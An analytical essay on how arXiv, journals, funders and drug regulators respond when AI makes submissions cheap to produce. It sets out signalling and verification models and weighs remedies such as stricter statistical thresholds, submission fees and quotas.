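# How Review Institutions Respond When AI Makes Evidence Cheap to Produce

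## Background: what reviewers rely on and what AI has made cheap

arXiv is an online repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators look over the submissions first. In September 2026 they had 40,363 to get through, against 20,569 in September 2024, and almost 9,000 support tickets came with them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave these figures when announcing arXiv's response, a limit on how often anyone may submit. Before AI, Boboris explained, there was a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, and moderators had to restrain only those who were well above it. The new rule is a stopgap while arXiv works out what a reasonable rate now is. It took effect on 1 October. That month arXiv received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's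 *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), which is about the same number per day as in September.

arXiv is a small example of a *review institution*, a body that decides on submissions by examining evidence. Courts, patent offices, drug regulators, journals and research funders are others. What they have in common is a dependence on people who know the subject well enough to judge it. The total time those people have for examining submissions is the institution's *review capacity*, and it grows slowly, because experts take years to train and most of them have other work.

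An institution that receives more submissions than it can read may ask applicants for more material, ask for a different kind of evidence, restrict who may submit, or have machines do some of the reading. Asking for more material is the familiar response, because stricter requirements used to produce fewer and better applications. When applicants can meet those requirements with software but an expert still has to read the result, stricter requirements might keep review reliable, or they might demand more time than reviewers have.

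### What effort used to tell a reviewer

Suppose a researcher applies for a grant and includes results from a pilot study. The results are evidence about whether the method works. The reviewer also learns from the pilot's existence that the applicant thought the idea was worth several months and was competent enough to run the study. Economists call this second kind of information a *costly signal*, meaning something that shows quality because weak applicants find it harder to produce than strong ones do.

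Ordinary writing also worked this way, though less well. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), a coherent manuscript was a weak signal of effort and selectivity as long as preparing one took a lot of work. Saunders (2026) adds in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* that someone who had spent months on a proof or a long argument usually knew where it was shaky, so a referee with a question had someone to ask. Small details carried a little information too. Gureckis (2026) points out in *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* that an author once had to consider whether an extra table or analysis justified the time, and that adding one is hard to resist when it takes a few seconds.

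AI removes effort from writing a paper without necessarily improving the information in it. A language model can turn thin results into a fluent, well-organised paper in an afternoon, but the results remain thin. The same tools can also find an author's mistakes or run an analysis that the author could not have managed alone. This makes the reviewer's job harder, because a paper that AI has improved in substance now looks like one it has only polished.

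The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists fifty types of interaction, from patent applications and grant proposals to fundraising letters, in which the effort required used to limit the number of senders. The best measurement in the list comes from job applications. Cui, Dias and Ye studied five million cover letters on a freelancing website and found that using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by about half. At the same time, the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a callback fell by 51%, and employers turned to applicants' work histories instead. Narayanan quotes the economist Judd Kessler's summary that tailoring became "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator". There is no reason to expect as large a loss for clinical trials, because a cover letter serves almost entirely as a signal about the applicant,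 while a trial contains a great deal of information however easy its report was to write.

The effort of writing also limited the number of submissions, whether or not it indicated quality. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) opens with the example of the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many people had pasted the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the output. The magazine had relied on the difficulty of writing a story to keep submissions to a number its editors could read. Schneier and Sanders find that courts, legislatures, newspapers and academic journals have implicitly relied on the difficulty of writing in the same way.

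### Generated, collected and machine-checkable evidence

How much AI changes a reviewer's position depends on the kind of evidence in the file. *Generated evidence* is text, analyses, citations and documents that software can produce at almost no cost. *Collected evidence* is data that requires patients, measurements, materials or time, so it remains expensive to collect even when software writes the text for free. *Machine-checkable evidence* is a submission that a program can verify as correct.

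Most files mix evidence that software can generate, evidence that someone has to collect, and evidence that a machine can check. A company seeking approval for a drug has to recruit patients and follow them, often for years, and a language model can't shorten that time. Software can, however, draft the summaries and study reports that accompany the trial data. A regulator can also rerun the company's analysis code on the data to see whether it gets the same results, but this checks only the arithmetic. In a patent application, software can generate the description of the invention, someone has to run the laboratory tests of a new compound, and a program can compare a claimed DNA sequence with published ones. A court may receive a written argument that took minutes to produce, together with a blood test that required a laboratory. A database can show whether the judgments cited in the argument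 exist, but a lawyer has to decide whether they support it. Journals have the purest example of machine-checkable evidence, a mathematical proof written for the proof checker Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows. Journals also print literature reviews, which software can generate, and measurements, which somebody has to take.

These categories describe where evidence came from, which a reader cannot always tell from the text. Software that can write a trial report can also fabricate the patient data. Collected evidence therefore keeps its value only if the institution can check its origin, for example through raw records, a dated plan or the right to inspect the laboratory.

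### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

In *The Verification Bottleneck*, Achim (2026) stresses that technology can change the resources needed to produce research at a different rate from those needed to establish its value. A submission's *verification cost* is the reviewer time needed to establish whether its claims hold. An AI system might write a forty-page proof in an hour, and a mathematician might need a week to find the gap in it. If the proof is in Lean, a computer can check it in a few minutes, and the mathematician only has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the author claims and that the theorem matters.

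AI has made checking easier too, though unevenly. According to Saunders, it helps mainly where a machine can test a claim against something definite. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between technical validation and endorsement by a journal. Technical validation checks whether a paper meets a stated standard of correctness, consistency or reproducibility, and AI can increasingly do this in bulk. Endorsement still relies on experts who are scarce and who are accountable for their verdict. The argument does not depend on humans being better than AI at judging a paper's significance.

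A journal whose reviewers have 1,000 hours a month can just keep up with 100 papers a month if each needs 10 hours of review. If it receives 200, each gets 5 hours. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* calculates that when output rises *k* times and capacity stays fixed, the time available per paper falls to 1/*k* of what it was. If the papers also grow longer, so that a proper check takes 15 hours, the journal needs 3,000 hours a month and still has only 1,000.

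Both the number of submissions and the work each one requires can strain a review institution. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which gathers 84 suspected cases from public bodies, calls a surge of either kind *flooding* when it strains the body receiving it. *Quantitative flooding* is a rise in the number of submissions, such as an AI assistant would cause by telling people which benefits they qualify for. *Qualitative flooding* is a rise in the length or complexity of each submission, as when the average complaint letter gets longer because chatbots draft it. Limiting the number of submissions per person does little to reduce qualitative flooding.

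Institutions have always coped partly through *triage*, a quick first check that decides which submissions get full review. Triage is fast because it relies on features that are visible at a glance, and polish was one of them. The blog post *ai is driving the cost of polish* describes communities that judged value by polish and now have to look for other signals, such as where a work came from and whether anyone can verify it. If triage stops separating good submissions from bad ones, full review has to do more of the sorting, and finding an error there takes hours.

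An institution may eventually run out of reviewers' time. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reports that a journal returned a paper unread and explained in a letter that its reviewing capacity "has not been able to keep pace" with submissions.

The excess seems to include useful work as well as junk. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws, but they closed the scheme on 1 February 2026 because of worthless AI-written reports. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) recounts that when they returned to their old reporting platform in March, the junk had stopped being a problem. Reports came in at about double the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. The share that turned out to be real vulnerabilities was back at or above its 2024 level, around 15 or 16%, and many of the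 rest identified ordinary bugs. The maintainers were getting better material than before, but they expected their overload to get worse because they have to fix the problems that true reports identify as well as read the reports.

### Asking for more, asking for something else, and limiting access

Suppose the editors of a psychology journal want to hold their standard as submissions rise, so they require every paper to include ten additional analyses, each testing whether the main result survives a change of assumptions. This is a *volume demand*, a requirement to supply more material of the same kind. It once had some force, because each analysis took an author time and a fragile result would tend to fail one of them. An author with an AI system can now produce ten in a morning, or run a hundred and submit the ten that came out well. The extra analyses may still expose an error if a referee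 reads them closely, but most of the work then falls on the referee. This raises the hours per paper in the arithmetic above, so a volume demand can itself cause qualitative flooding.

Alternatively, the editors could insist on preregistered data. Before collecting any, authors would publish a dated plan that states their hypothesis and how they will test it. This is a *quality demand*, a requirement for evidence that is more reliable or harder to produce, or for a stricter statistical threshold. Authors can use software to write the plan, but they still have to recruit five hundred real participants, and the referee can check the finished paper against the plan. A stricter threshold is less dependable. It means more work for authors who have to collect a larger sample, but if the data already exist, they may be able to meet it by trying more analyses.

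The third option is to charge a fee. Like a cap or an identity check, a fee is an *access limit*, a condition on submitting at all. Access limits affect how many papers are submitted without regulating their content. arXiv's cap of two submissions a month is another example. It applies to the person who submits, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by having members take turns.

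arXiv has also tried a quality demand. In autumn 2025, as Avasthi (2026) recalls, it announced that review articles and position papers would need to pass peer review before it would take them. This spares arXiv's moderators by relying on checks that journals make, and journals are short of reviewers too. Avasthi objects more strongly to the cap, which in her view lets moderators' time decide how much science enters the record each month. A researcher with automated equipment and AI agents may honestly have more than two papers' worth of results.

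### Whom the effort kept out

The old barriers also stopped people with good claims. Requiring effort sorts applicants well only when the work is harder for those with weak cases, and much paperwork is hard for reasons unrelated to the case. A chemist who writes poor English struggles to write a manuscript in English whether or not the chemistry is sound. A tenant without a lawyer finds a court form confusing even when the landlord is plainly in the wrong.

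Schmitz and colleagues draw on public administration research that divides such burdens into three kinds. *Learning costs* are the work of finding out what one is entitled to and how the rules operate. *Compliance costs* come from filling in forms, assembling documents and meeting deadlines, and *psychological costs* come from dealing with a bureaucracy repeatedly. AI can lower all three. Demand often rises when burdens fall, and it did so before language models existed. For example, reports went up by 33% after Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services. Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that administrative procedures are difficult to use, often deliberately, and that the difficulty helps ration demand. Part of any surge may therefore come from people requesting what they were already entitled to.

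Schneier and Sanders think AI writing assistance should be available to everyone. Well-funded researchers could always hire someone to improve their prose, and for many scientists whose first language is not English, such help was necessary but expensive. Rich people have long paid writers to present their opinions persuasively. Schneier and Sanders draw the line at fraud. A citizen may use AI to describe her own experience to a legislator, but a lobbyist who uses it to write as many different citizens is deceiving the reader. This distinction is sensible, but it does not solve the problem of capacity, because honest letters take as long to read as dishonest ones.

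The access argument also bears on the choice of remedy. Schmitz and colleagues find that fees and similar obstacles are the fastest responses for a government to deploy, but that they often make access less equal. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, shows that a fee can shut some authors out of journals and repositories altogether. Endorsement rules, under which an established researcher must vouch for a newcomer, can reduce abuse but are hardest on independent scholars and people at poorly connected institutions. Demands for higher quality also limit access. AI can help a researcher without money write as well as a well-funded laboratory does, but it can't provide the laboratory they need when a journal asks for new measurements.

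## Models of raising requirements as production gets cheaper

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence gave the classic account of a costly signal. He explained how a degree could help employers find able workers even if the workers had learned nothing useful while getting it. Able people find studying easier. If the degree takes enough work, only they will think the higher wage for graduates is worth the trouble, so employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability.

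A review institution that asks for longer files relies on the same logic as Spence's model, except that someone has to read the files, while the employer in the model only has to glance at a diploma.

### How many pages keep weak applicants out

Suppose a funder offers grants worth 100 units of effort to any applicant. Writing a convincing page of a proposal takes a weak applicant 10 units and a strong applicant 5. If the funder requires ten pages, a weak applicant must put in 100 units to win a grant worth 100, and so gains nothing by applying. A strong applicant puts in 50 and has a net gain of 50. Reviewers need 0.1 hours per page, so each proposal takes an hour and they can review 1,000 proposals in 1,000 hours.

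Now AI cuts the cost of writing to a tenth of what it was for everyone. Ten pages cost a weak applicant only 10, so weak applicants apply too. The funder can deter them again by requiring 100 pages. Strong applicants then spend 50, the same as before, so they gain nothing from cheaper writing. Reviewers are much worse off, because each file now takes them ten hours and they can read only 100 files in their 1,000 hours.

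In symbols, let *V* be the value of acceptance, *w* and *s* the cost of a page to weak and strong applicants, and *h* the hours needed to check a page. The funder has to require *V/w* pages. Strong applicants spend *Vs/w*, and reviewers spend *hV/w* hours on each file. When *w* and *s* fall in proportion, the strong applicant's total cost stays the same, but the reviewers' hours grow without limit. *Costly Signalling in DAOs* (2024), which applies the theory to organisations run through blockchain software, describes signals as becoming more costly until faking is no longer worthwhile. That is true here of the applicant's total cost, which the extra pages restore to its old level, but the theory usually leaves out the reviewers' time.

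| Case | Cost per page, weak / strong | Pages needed | Strong applicant spends | Hours per file | Files per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 / 5 | 10 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Writing ten times cheaper | 1 / 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Writing and checking both ten times cheaper | 1 / 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 1,000 |
| AI helps weak applicants more | 1 / 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
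| AI removes the difference | 1 / 1 | no number works | – | – | – |

The overload disappears if checking speeds up as much as writing does. If checking speeds up less, the overload only shrinks. For example, if checking becomes five times faster and writing ten times faster, a file that took one hour to check now takes two. If weak and strong applicants need equal effort to write with AI, longer forms no longer help the funder tell them apart, because any requirement that deters weak applicants also deters strong ones.

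Suppose instead that AI helps strong applicants more, so that a page costs them only 0.1. They now spend 10 to prove themselves and should be better off. Reviewers still have to read 100 pages, because the number of pages needed doesn't depend on the strong applicants' costs. A requirement can therefore work very well as a signal and still overwhelm the reviewers.

If the funder only counted pages, applicants would soon fill them with padding, which takes no effort to write. Spot checks are more promising. A reviewer who reads ten random pages of a 100-page application is back to one hour per application, and if one bad page is enough for rejection, an applicant with many bad pages will probably be caught. But a single false page will go undetected nine times in ten, and in a proof or a safety analysis, one false page may invalidate the whole document.

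### When AI helps the weaker applicant more

There is some evidence that AI does help weak applicants more. In field experiments on cover letters, Abbas Nejad and colleagues (2026), in *Labor market signals*, found that language models improved the letters of lower-quality applicants most. (It did not get them more interviews, because the improvement was mainly in the standardised parts of the letter, to which recruiters pay less attention.)

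In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models applicants who choose between writing by hand and paying for AI. The reviewer sees the finished product but can't tell how it was made. Weak applicants save more effort by using AI, so they start using it at a lower standard of work than strong applicants do.

In the funder's example, suppose an AI subscription costs 40 and reduces the cost of a page to 2 for a weak applicant and 1 for a strong one. The subscription pays for itself after five pages for the weak applicant and after ten for the strong one. Between five and ten pages, the weak applicant uses AI and pays 2 for each extra page, while the strong applicant still writes by hand and pays 5. Raising the requirement from five pages to ten therefore costs strong applicants an extra 25 and weak ones only 10, the opposite of what the funder wanted. To keep weak applicants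 out, the funder has to require thirty pages, which would cost them 40 for the subscription and 60 for the pages. Strong applicants then pay 70, up from 50 before AI.

Sometimes strong applicants decide that recognition isn't worth such a leap. They then stop trying to stand out, and everyone submits much the same thing, which economists call *pooling*. A reviewer can then only assume that each application comes from an average applicant.

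Vaccari also lets applicants prove themselves in a way AI can't easily imitate, such as a supervised work trial, and assumes that strong applicants have a bigger cost advantage there than in writing. They stand out at the lowest cost by doing as much of the trial as the institution can supervise and adding written material only if the trial alone doesn't deter imitators. Complete pooling can persist only when applicants have used all the available supervision, since otherwise a strong applicant could stand out by doing slightly more of the trial. If a funder can supervise a trial that would cost a weak applicant 100, it needs no extra pages.

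More supervision doesn't always help in Vaccari's model. When a single company sells the AI, a higher minimum of supervised evidence can lead it to switch from designing its tool for strong applicants to designing it for weak ones, which makes applications less informative. This result deserves less weight than the rest because it depends on a monopolist designing the product around one group's attempts to impress. When two or more companies offer the same finished technology, competition lowers the price to the cost of computing, and signals fully reveal ability.

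*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who build up skills, use AI and trade in what they produce. According to Achim's summary, stronger workers can still set themselves apart when AI does the producing, but the burden of doing so is heavier. Vaccari similarly reports that cheaper AI can raise the performance a worker needs to show. In Vaccari's own model, this extra effort can outweigh what AI saves, leaving society worse off than it was without AI even though everybody learns exactly who is able.

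### What happened when job proposals became free

The best attempt to measure the loss of a signal is *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which studies the market for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Clients on the site post small jobs, and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job advertised, and click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it. They could also see who had used the AI writing tool that the site introduced in April 2023.

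Before language models, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on a site where bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Clients had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. After language models spread, clients' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took freelancers more time were less tailored, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired freelancer would complete the work.

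Galdin and Silbert then estimated a version of Spence's model using the data from before language models. In it, more able freelancers find it easier to put effort into a proposal, and clients infer ability from the result. A freelancer at the 80th percentile of ability was worth $97 more to a client than one at the 20th. They then simulated the same market with no written signal, so clients saw only the bids and what the site shows about each freelancer, such as reputation. Clients hired the top fifth by ability 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and freelancers as a group lost 4% of their surplus (what they gain from working after their costs).

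These last figures come from a simulation in which the signal disappears and nothing replaces it. Real clients look for replacements. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye), which used data from the same website, found that employers turned to work histories. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in which people judging pitches made 4–9% more errors about the candidates' expertise when the candidates could use AI. Their demand for costlier evidence, such as background investigations, rose by about 6–9%. How much a replacement helps depends on how well it predicts ability. On Freelancer.com, differences in visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability, so clients who relied on them instead would have recovered little of the lost information.

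In the simulation, clients gained by less than 1% because they got weaker freelancers at lower prices. A patent office or a journal doesn't get this benefit, because it doesn't pay less for a bad submission.

### Achim's model of an editor with too few reviewers

Clients on a freelancing site can read a short proposal in a minute, but in Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck*, reading is the main burden. The model has researchers who know how good their projects are, an editor who doesn't, and reviewers who volunteer their time.

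The editor can see a paper's *scope*, or how much it attempts. A broader paper takes more work to produce and gives reviewers more to check, but it may also be more valuable. The editor chooses the *review depth*, or how intensively reviewers test the paper. Scope and depth together determine the *reviewer load* in hours, so a broad paper may take longer to review than a narrow one even if reviewers test it less intensively. The aim is to maximise *verified value*, the scientific contribution that review can be expected to establish.

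In Achim's version, reviewers of a paper with scope *x* and depth *r* plan to spend *xr* hours on it and confirm a sound idea with probability 1 − e^(−λ*r*), where λ is how quickly decisive evidence turns up. With λ = 1 and a depth of 1, they confirm 63% of sound ideas, taking up to two hours for a paper with a scope of 2 and up to ten for one with a scope of 10. Doubling the depth raises that share to 86% and doubles the planned hours.

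The editor announces a menu of packages, each combining a required scope with a depth of review. Strong researchers should choose the ambitious package and weak ones the modest package, and the editor has to make sure that they want to. This is the *incentive constraint*. For a weak researcher it comes to the following:

extra benefit of the ambitious package ≤ extra cost of producing its larger scope

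If the ambitious package is worth 30 to a weak researcher and the modest one is worth 20, the additional scope must take effort equivalent to at least 10 to deter that researcher from choosing the ambitious package. When AI cuts that effort to 1, the editor can restore the deterrent by demanding far more scope, which reviewers then have to check, or by making the packages more alike, which defeats part of the purpose of having two. Achim proves that an editor who keeps a fixed gap between the packages, while still verifying something of value in the ambitious papers, will eventually need more reviewer time than any finite budget allows. The hundred-page proposal is a special case of this result.

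#### Why strong papers get too little scrutiny

An editor who could see quality would divide reviewers' time so that the last hour spent on each paper established the same amount of knowledge. An editor who can't see quality also has to consider how review affects researchers' choices, because researchers in this model want thorough review. Deeper review in the ambitious package attracts weak researchers to it, while deeper review in the modest package encourages them to stay with that one. The editor therefore spends less time on strong papers, and more on weak ones, than would establish the most knowledge. Even if the last hour established three units of knowledge on a strong paper and one on a weak paper, the editor wouldn't move time to the strong paper, because weak researchers would then imitate strong ones. Strong researchers also have to write broader papers than would make the best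 use of reviewers' time.

This part of the argument assumes that every researcher gains from deeper review. Many would not, particularly those with something to hide. Authors who only want another publication on their CV would prefer a hurried review, so reviewing ambitious papers thoroughly would deter weak authors instead of attracting them. That could shrink the distortion or even reverse it. The growing burden of reading doesn't depend on this assumption, since the applicants in the page example care only about acceptance.

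#### Why verified knowledge stops growing

Achim shows that beyond some level of technology, even the best possible editor gets no more verified knowledge from the same reviewer hours as production gets cheaper, and may get less. At that stage, the only remaining incentive problem is keeping weak researchers from imitating strong ones. Any menu that prevents imitation when production is very cheap would also have prevented it a little earlier, when imitation was harder. The earlier editor could have used the same menu and got the same result, so the later editor can't do better.

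Reviewers then add to the loss by volunteering fewer hours, because they expect an average hour of reviewing to contribute less. For example, if 10% more hours would yield 5% more verified knowledge, and the burden on reviewers rises with the square of the hours they give, an initial 3% loss of verified knowledge becomes a 4% loss.

In one case that Achim computed, the decline eventually stops. The editor first raises the scope required of strong researchers, then makes the two packages more similar, and finally offers everyone the same one, after which cheaper production makes no further difference. In other cases, the decline continues as long as production keeps getting cheaper. This happens when asking strong researchers for broader papers and examining those papers less deeply saves reviewers' time. The editor then has a reason to keep two packages, and must keep deterring other researchers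 from posing as strong ones to get the better package.

If the editor can observe quality, however, cheaper production never reduces verified knowledge or the time reviewers offer, and it may increase both until they level off. The damage therefore comes from the editor's inability to observe quality. It doesn't depend on growth in submissions, since the number of researchers in the model is fixed. Any such growth would add the queueing problem described in the previous section.

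#### What the model assumes about reviewers

Achim assumes that production technology neither lowers the cost of an hour of a reviewer's time nor reduces the hours needed to check a given paper to a given depth. The second assumption is the weaker one, because AI clearly helps with some checking. Achim treats such help as a separate improvement and proves that it can only raise the amount of knowledge that reviewers establish. The model can't determine whether this help will arrive fast enough to cancel the bottleneck. Achim also doesn't estimate how cheap production must become before the decline starts, so the result doesn't show whether journals have reached that point or when they might.

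The remedies follow from the two constraints. Programs that check calculations, code or formal proofs reduce reviewers' workload and let experts focus on novelty and significance. Better initial information, such as evidence about a study's methods that authors can't manipulate, helps the editor send reviewers to strong papers without demanding huge scope. This information becomes more valuable as production gets cheaper. Achim also considers submission fees that rise with scope and a market in reviewer time. Both depend on how well institutions can set prices.

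A fall in verified knowledge need not make society worse off overall. Cheaper production saves researchers time and money, and these savings may exceed the loss. In the model, reviewers may also spend more or less time on review than is socially worthwhile.

#### Requirements that nobody chose

Glenn Ellison's *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* (2002) describes how requirements can rise without anyone deciding that they should, whereas Achim's editor raises them on purpose. Ellison separates the importance of a paper's main idea, *q*, from the craftsmanship with which the author presents and develops it, *r*. Referees learn the current standard partly from how journals treat the papers they submit themselves. They slightly overrate these papers, so they conclude from a demanding report that journals must care a great deal about craftsmanship, and they ask for more of it when they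 referee. Over time the profession gives more weight to *r* and less to *q*.

As Achim points out, generative AI reduces the effort that craftsmanship takes. A journal whose standards had drifted toward craftsmanship, as Ellison describes, would now be rewarding something authors can produce with almost no effort, and its referees would keep asking for more of it out of habit.

### Stricter tests in place of longer files

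When weak and strong applicants face the same costs, the page requirement in the example can't separate them, but a statistical test can, because a good product is more likely to pass. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, uses this to explain why drug regulators and others insist on a low rate of false positives.

A company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't. The company can pay for a trial, whose result is honest but subject to chance, and the regulator has announced in advance how strong the result must be. If the drug wins approval the company makes a profit, whether the drug works or not. A company with a useless drug will therefore run the trial only if

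probability of passing by luck × profit from approval > cost of the trial

The regulator can keep the probability that a useless drug passes by luck below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. If a trial costs 50 million and approval is worth 1 billion, the limit is 0.05. At that limit, a useless drug earns 50 million on average, which just covers the trial, and a slightly worse drug loses money. If the trial costs 5 million, the limit falls to 0.005. As long as the probability stays below the limit, companies with useless drugs don't apply.

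Tetenov treats a significance test mainly as a deterrent, whereas textbooks treat it as a way of learning whether a drug works. The right threshold then depends on money instead of convention. Tetenov proves that a threshold set this way is the best rule for a regulator who wants to guard against the worst possible mix of applicants. Assuming the worst makes sense if the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited. An earlier draft, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), gives the example of educational reforms, of which anyone could invent thousands. Language models have since made inventing them even easier.

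A stricter threshold adds hardly any reading, unlike a demand for more pages. The trial report is as long as before, and the reviewer compares the p-value of its main result with 0.005 instead of 0.05. The regulator responds to a tenfold fall in costs by changing this number in its rules, while in the page example the same fall led to ten times as much reading per file.

The change in the limit also depends on how much of the cost AI can remove. If software saves 2 million on the paperwork for a trial that costs 50 million, the limit moves from 0.05 to 0.048, a negligible change. Under the formula, the limit should change drastically only where AI makes the evidence itself cheap.

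#### What good products lose

A stricter test also rejects more good drugs. Suppose a drug's true benefit is three times the trial's standard error (the typical size of the random error in its result). At a threshold of 0.05, the result has to exceed 1.64 standard errors, and the drug passes 91% of the time. At 0.005, the result has to exceed 2.58 standard errors, and the drug passes 66% of the time. The company could get back to 91% by recruiting about 72% more patients. If trials had become ten times cheaper, the larger trial would cost 8.6 million, still far less than the original 50 million. If the regulator had tightened the threshold while trials stayed expensive, the company would pay full price for the extra recruits, and patients who need the drug would wait longer for it.

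A company whose good drug fails by bad luck may find it worthwhile to pay for another trial. A company with a useless drug won't, because if one trial loses money on average, repeated trials lose more. The rule allows second chances without encouraging companies to keep testing useless drugs, as long as each trial costs the full price and the regulator counts them all.

A stricter test isn't always better. In slides from a 2017 course, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov compares the deterrent rule with that of a regulator who has a definite view about how many proposals are good. This regulator always sets a lower bar, which lets a few slightly harmful products through but gives every good one a better chance of approval. The two rules converge as the regulator becomes convinced that nearly all possible proposals are bad. Tetenov also notes that regulators can't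 see the proposals a strict test has deterred, so once it is in place they are unlikely to find out whether their pessimism is justified.

In the same slides, Tetenov put the profit from an average approved drug at $802 million. An average late-stage trial cost $119.2 million, which gives a limit of 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, with profits about 5.5 times as high, the limit is 2.7%. On these figures, the average company should already expect to lose money testing a useless drug at the ordinary 5% level, though a company hoping to sell a blockbuster might expect a profit. Tetenov had no data on costs and profits for individual drugs, so the calculation misses much of the variation between them.

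#### When extra tests cost nothing

The deterrent fails if a company can pay for one trial and then test as many outcomes as it likes. If it tests twenty independent outcomes at the 0.05 level, a useless drug has a 64% chance of at least one success. With approval worth 1 billion, the expected return is about 640 million on a trial that costs 50 million.

Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, work out how much stricter a regulator should be when an applicant tests several hypotheses at once. If the cost of testing rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, the regulator needs no correction. If all the costs are fixed, so that additional hypotheses cost nothing, the regulator should divide its significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. With twenty outcomes and a threshold of 0.05, this means testing each at 0.0025, which keeps the chance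 that a useless drug passes any of them at about 5%.

AI moves research towards the case of fixed costs. The journal that demanded ten extra analyses in the previous section would therefore need a stricter threshold for each, and the editors would have to know how many analyses the author actually ran to set it. In *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, Michaillat and McCloskey avoid the need for this count by calculating how much stricter the threshold must be to keep false positives at the intended rate after researchers have done whatever they can to meet it.

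Neither correction helps much if the applicant invented the data. Tetenov's rule assumes credible results and proof that the company spent the money. If software could fabricate a convincing trial for 10,000, the same formula would give a threshold of 0.00001, and an honest trial of the drug that had passed 91% of the time would pass about 10% of the time. Inspecting the hospital would be a much better use of the regulator's effort than lowering the threshold, and one inspection takes the same time whatever the threshold is.

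## Models of fees, quotas and certification

A submission fee can deter authors of weak papers without giving reviewers more to read. Suppose acceptance by a journal is worth 100 to an author, and reviewers accept 60% of strong papers and 10% of weak ones. Submitting is then worth 60 on average to the author of a strong paper and 10 to the author of a weak one, so any fee between 10 and 60 deters only authors of weak papers. If AI polish raises a weak paper's chance of acceptance to 30%, the fee must exceed 30 to deter its author. If polish raises that chance to 60%, any fee that deters authors of weak papers also deters authors of strong ones.

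Making papers easier to write weakens fees less than it weakened the page requirement. If a paper used to take effort worth 15, that effort alone deterred authors with a 10% chance of acceptance. Once writing takes no effort, a fee of 15 deters the same authors. Reviewers still spend the same number of hours on each paper. Fees stop working only when weak papers pass review almost as often as strong ones.

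To deter weak papers, a journal must charge authors even if it rejects the paper. If it charges 40 only on acceptance, the author of a weak paper still has a 10% chance of gaining 60, so submitting is still worthwhile. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) shows that a bill payable later, whatever the decision, deters as well as an upfront fee of the same present value if the journal can enforce it. Later payment also helps authors who have no cash today. Refunding an upfront fee after the decision doesn't help them, because they still have to find the money first.

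Fees also depend on authors knowing their chances of acceptance. Lawford cites a survey at a major computer science conference, where the median author predicted a 70% chance and the actual rate was about 25%. If acceptance is worth 100, an author who believes a weak paper has a 70% chance will pay up to 70 to submit it, more than a realistic author would pay to submit a strong one.

### Who cannot pay

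In the example after AI polish, a fee of 35 should deter weak papers but not strong ones, provided that 35 means the same to every author. An author without a grant may find money twice as hard to spare, so the fee feels like 70 and they don't submit a strong paper worth 60 to submit. An author with a generous department may feel the fee as 17 and submit a weak paper worth 30.

In Fourie's terms, a fee selects the papers whose authors value submitting most. These are the best papers only if authors who value submitting more also tend to have better work. The obvious remedy is a waiver, but its effect on quality depends on whether the authors it lets back in are better or worse than those already submitting. A waiver also reduces revenue and brings in more papers to review, so to keep its review load constant, a journal has to raise the fee for everyone else.

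### Waiting as part of the price

Fourie's model also accounts for the fact that a rejected paper usually goes to another journal. Suppose the next journal is certain to publish the paper, and publication there is worth 60 to the author. Acceptance at the better journal is then worth only 40 more. Submitting there first is worth an extra 24 for a strong paper, 4 for a weak one and 12 for a weak one with AI polish, so the useful fees lie between 12 and 24 instead of between 30 and 60.

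Waiting for a decision also deters authors from submitting. If each author would pay 3 to avoid a slow review, a fee just above 9 is enough to deter those with polished but weak papers. Slower review lowers the fee a journal needs, so a low fee doesn't show that it has reviewers to spare.

Delay and money deter authors in similar ways, but only money can pay for reviewing. If a journal charges 100 per submission, sends half its submissions to referees and gets three reports on each of those, it receives an average of 1.5 reports per submission and could pay about 67 for each report. Fourie stresses that this is just arithmetic. Whether such payments would produce more reviewing depends on how referees respond, which cannot be inferred from posted fees. Delay does help the system in one way, because rejected papers take longer to reach the next journal. Lawford mentions a model by Christopher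 Cotton in which combining moderate fees with moderate delays screens submissions best.

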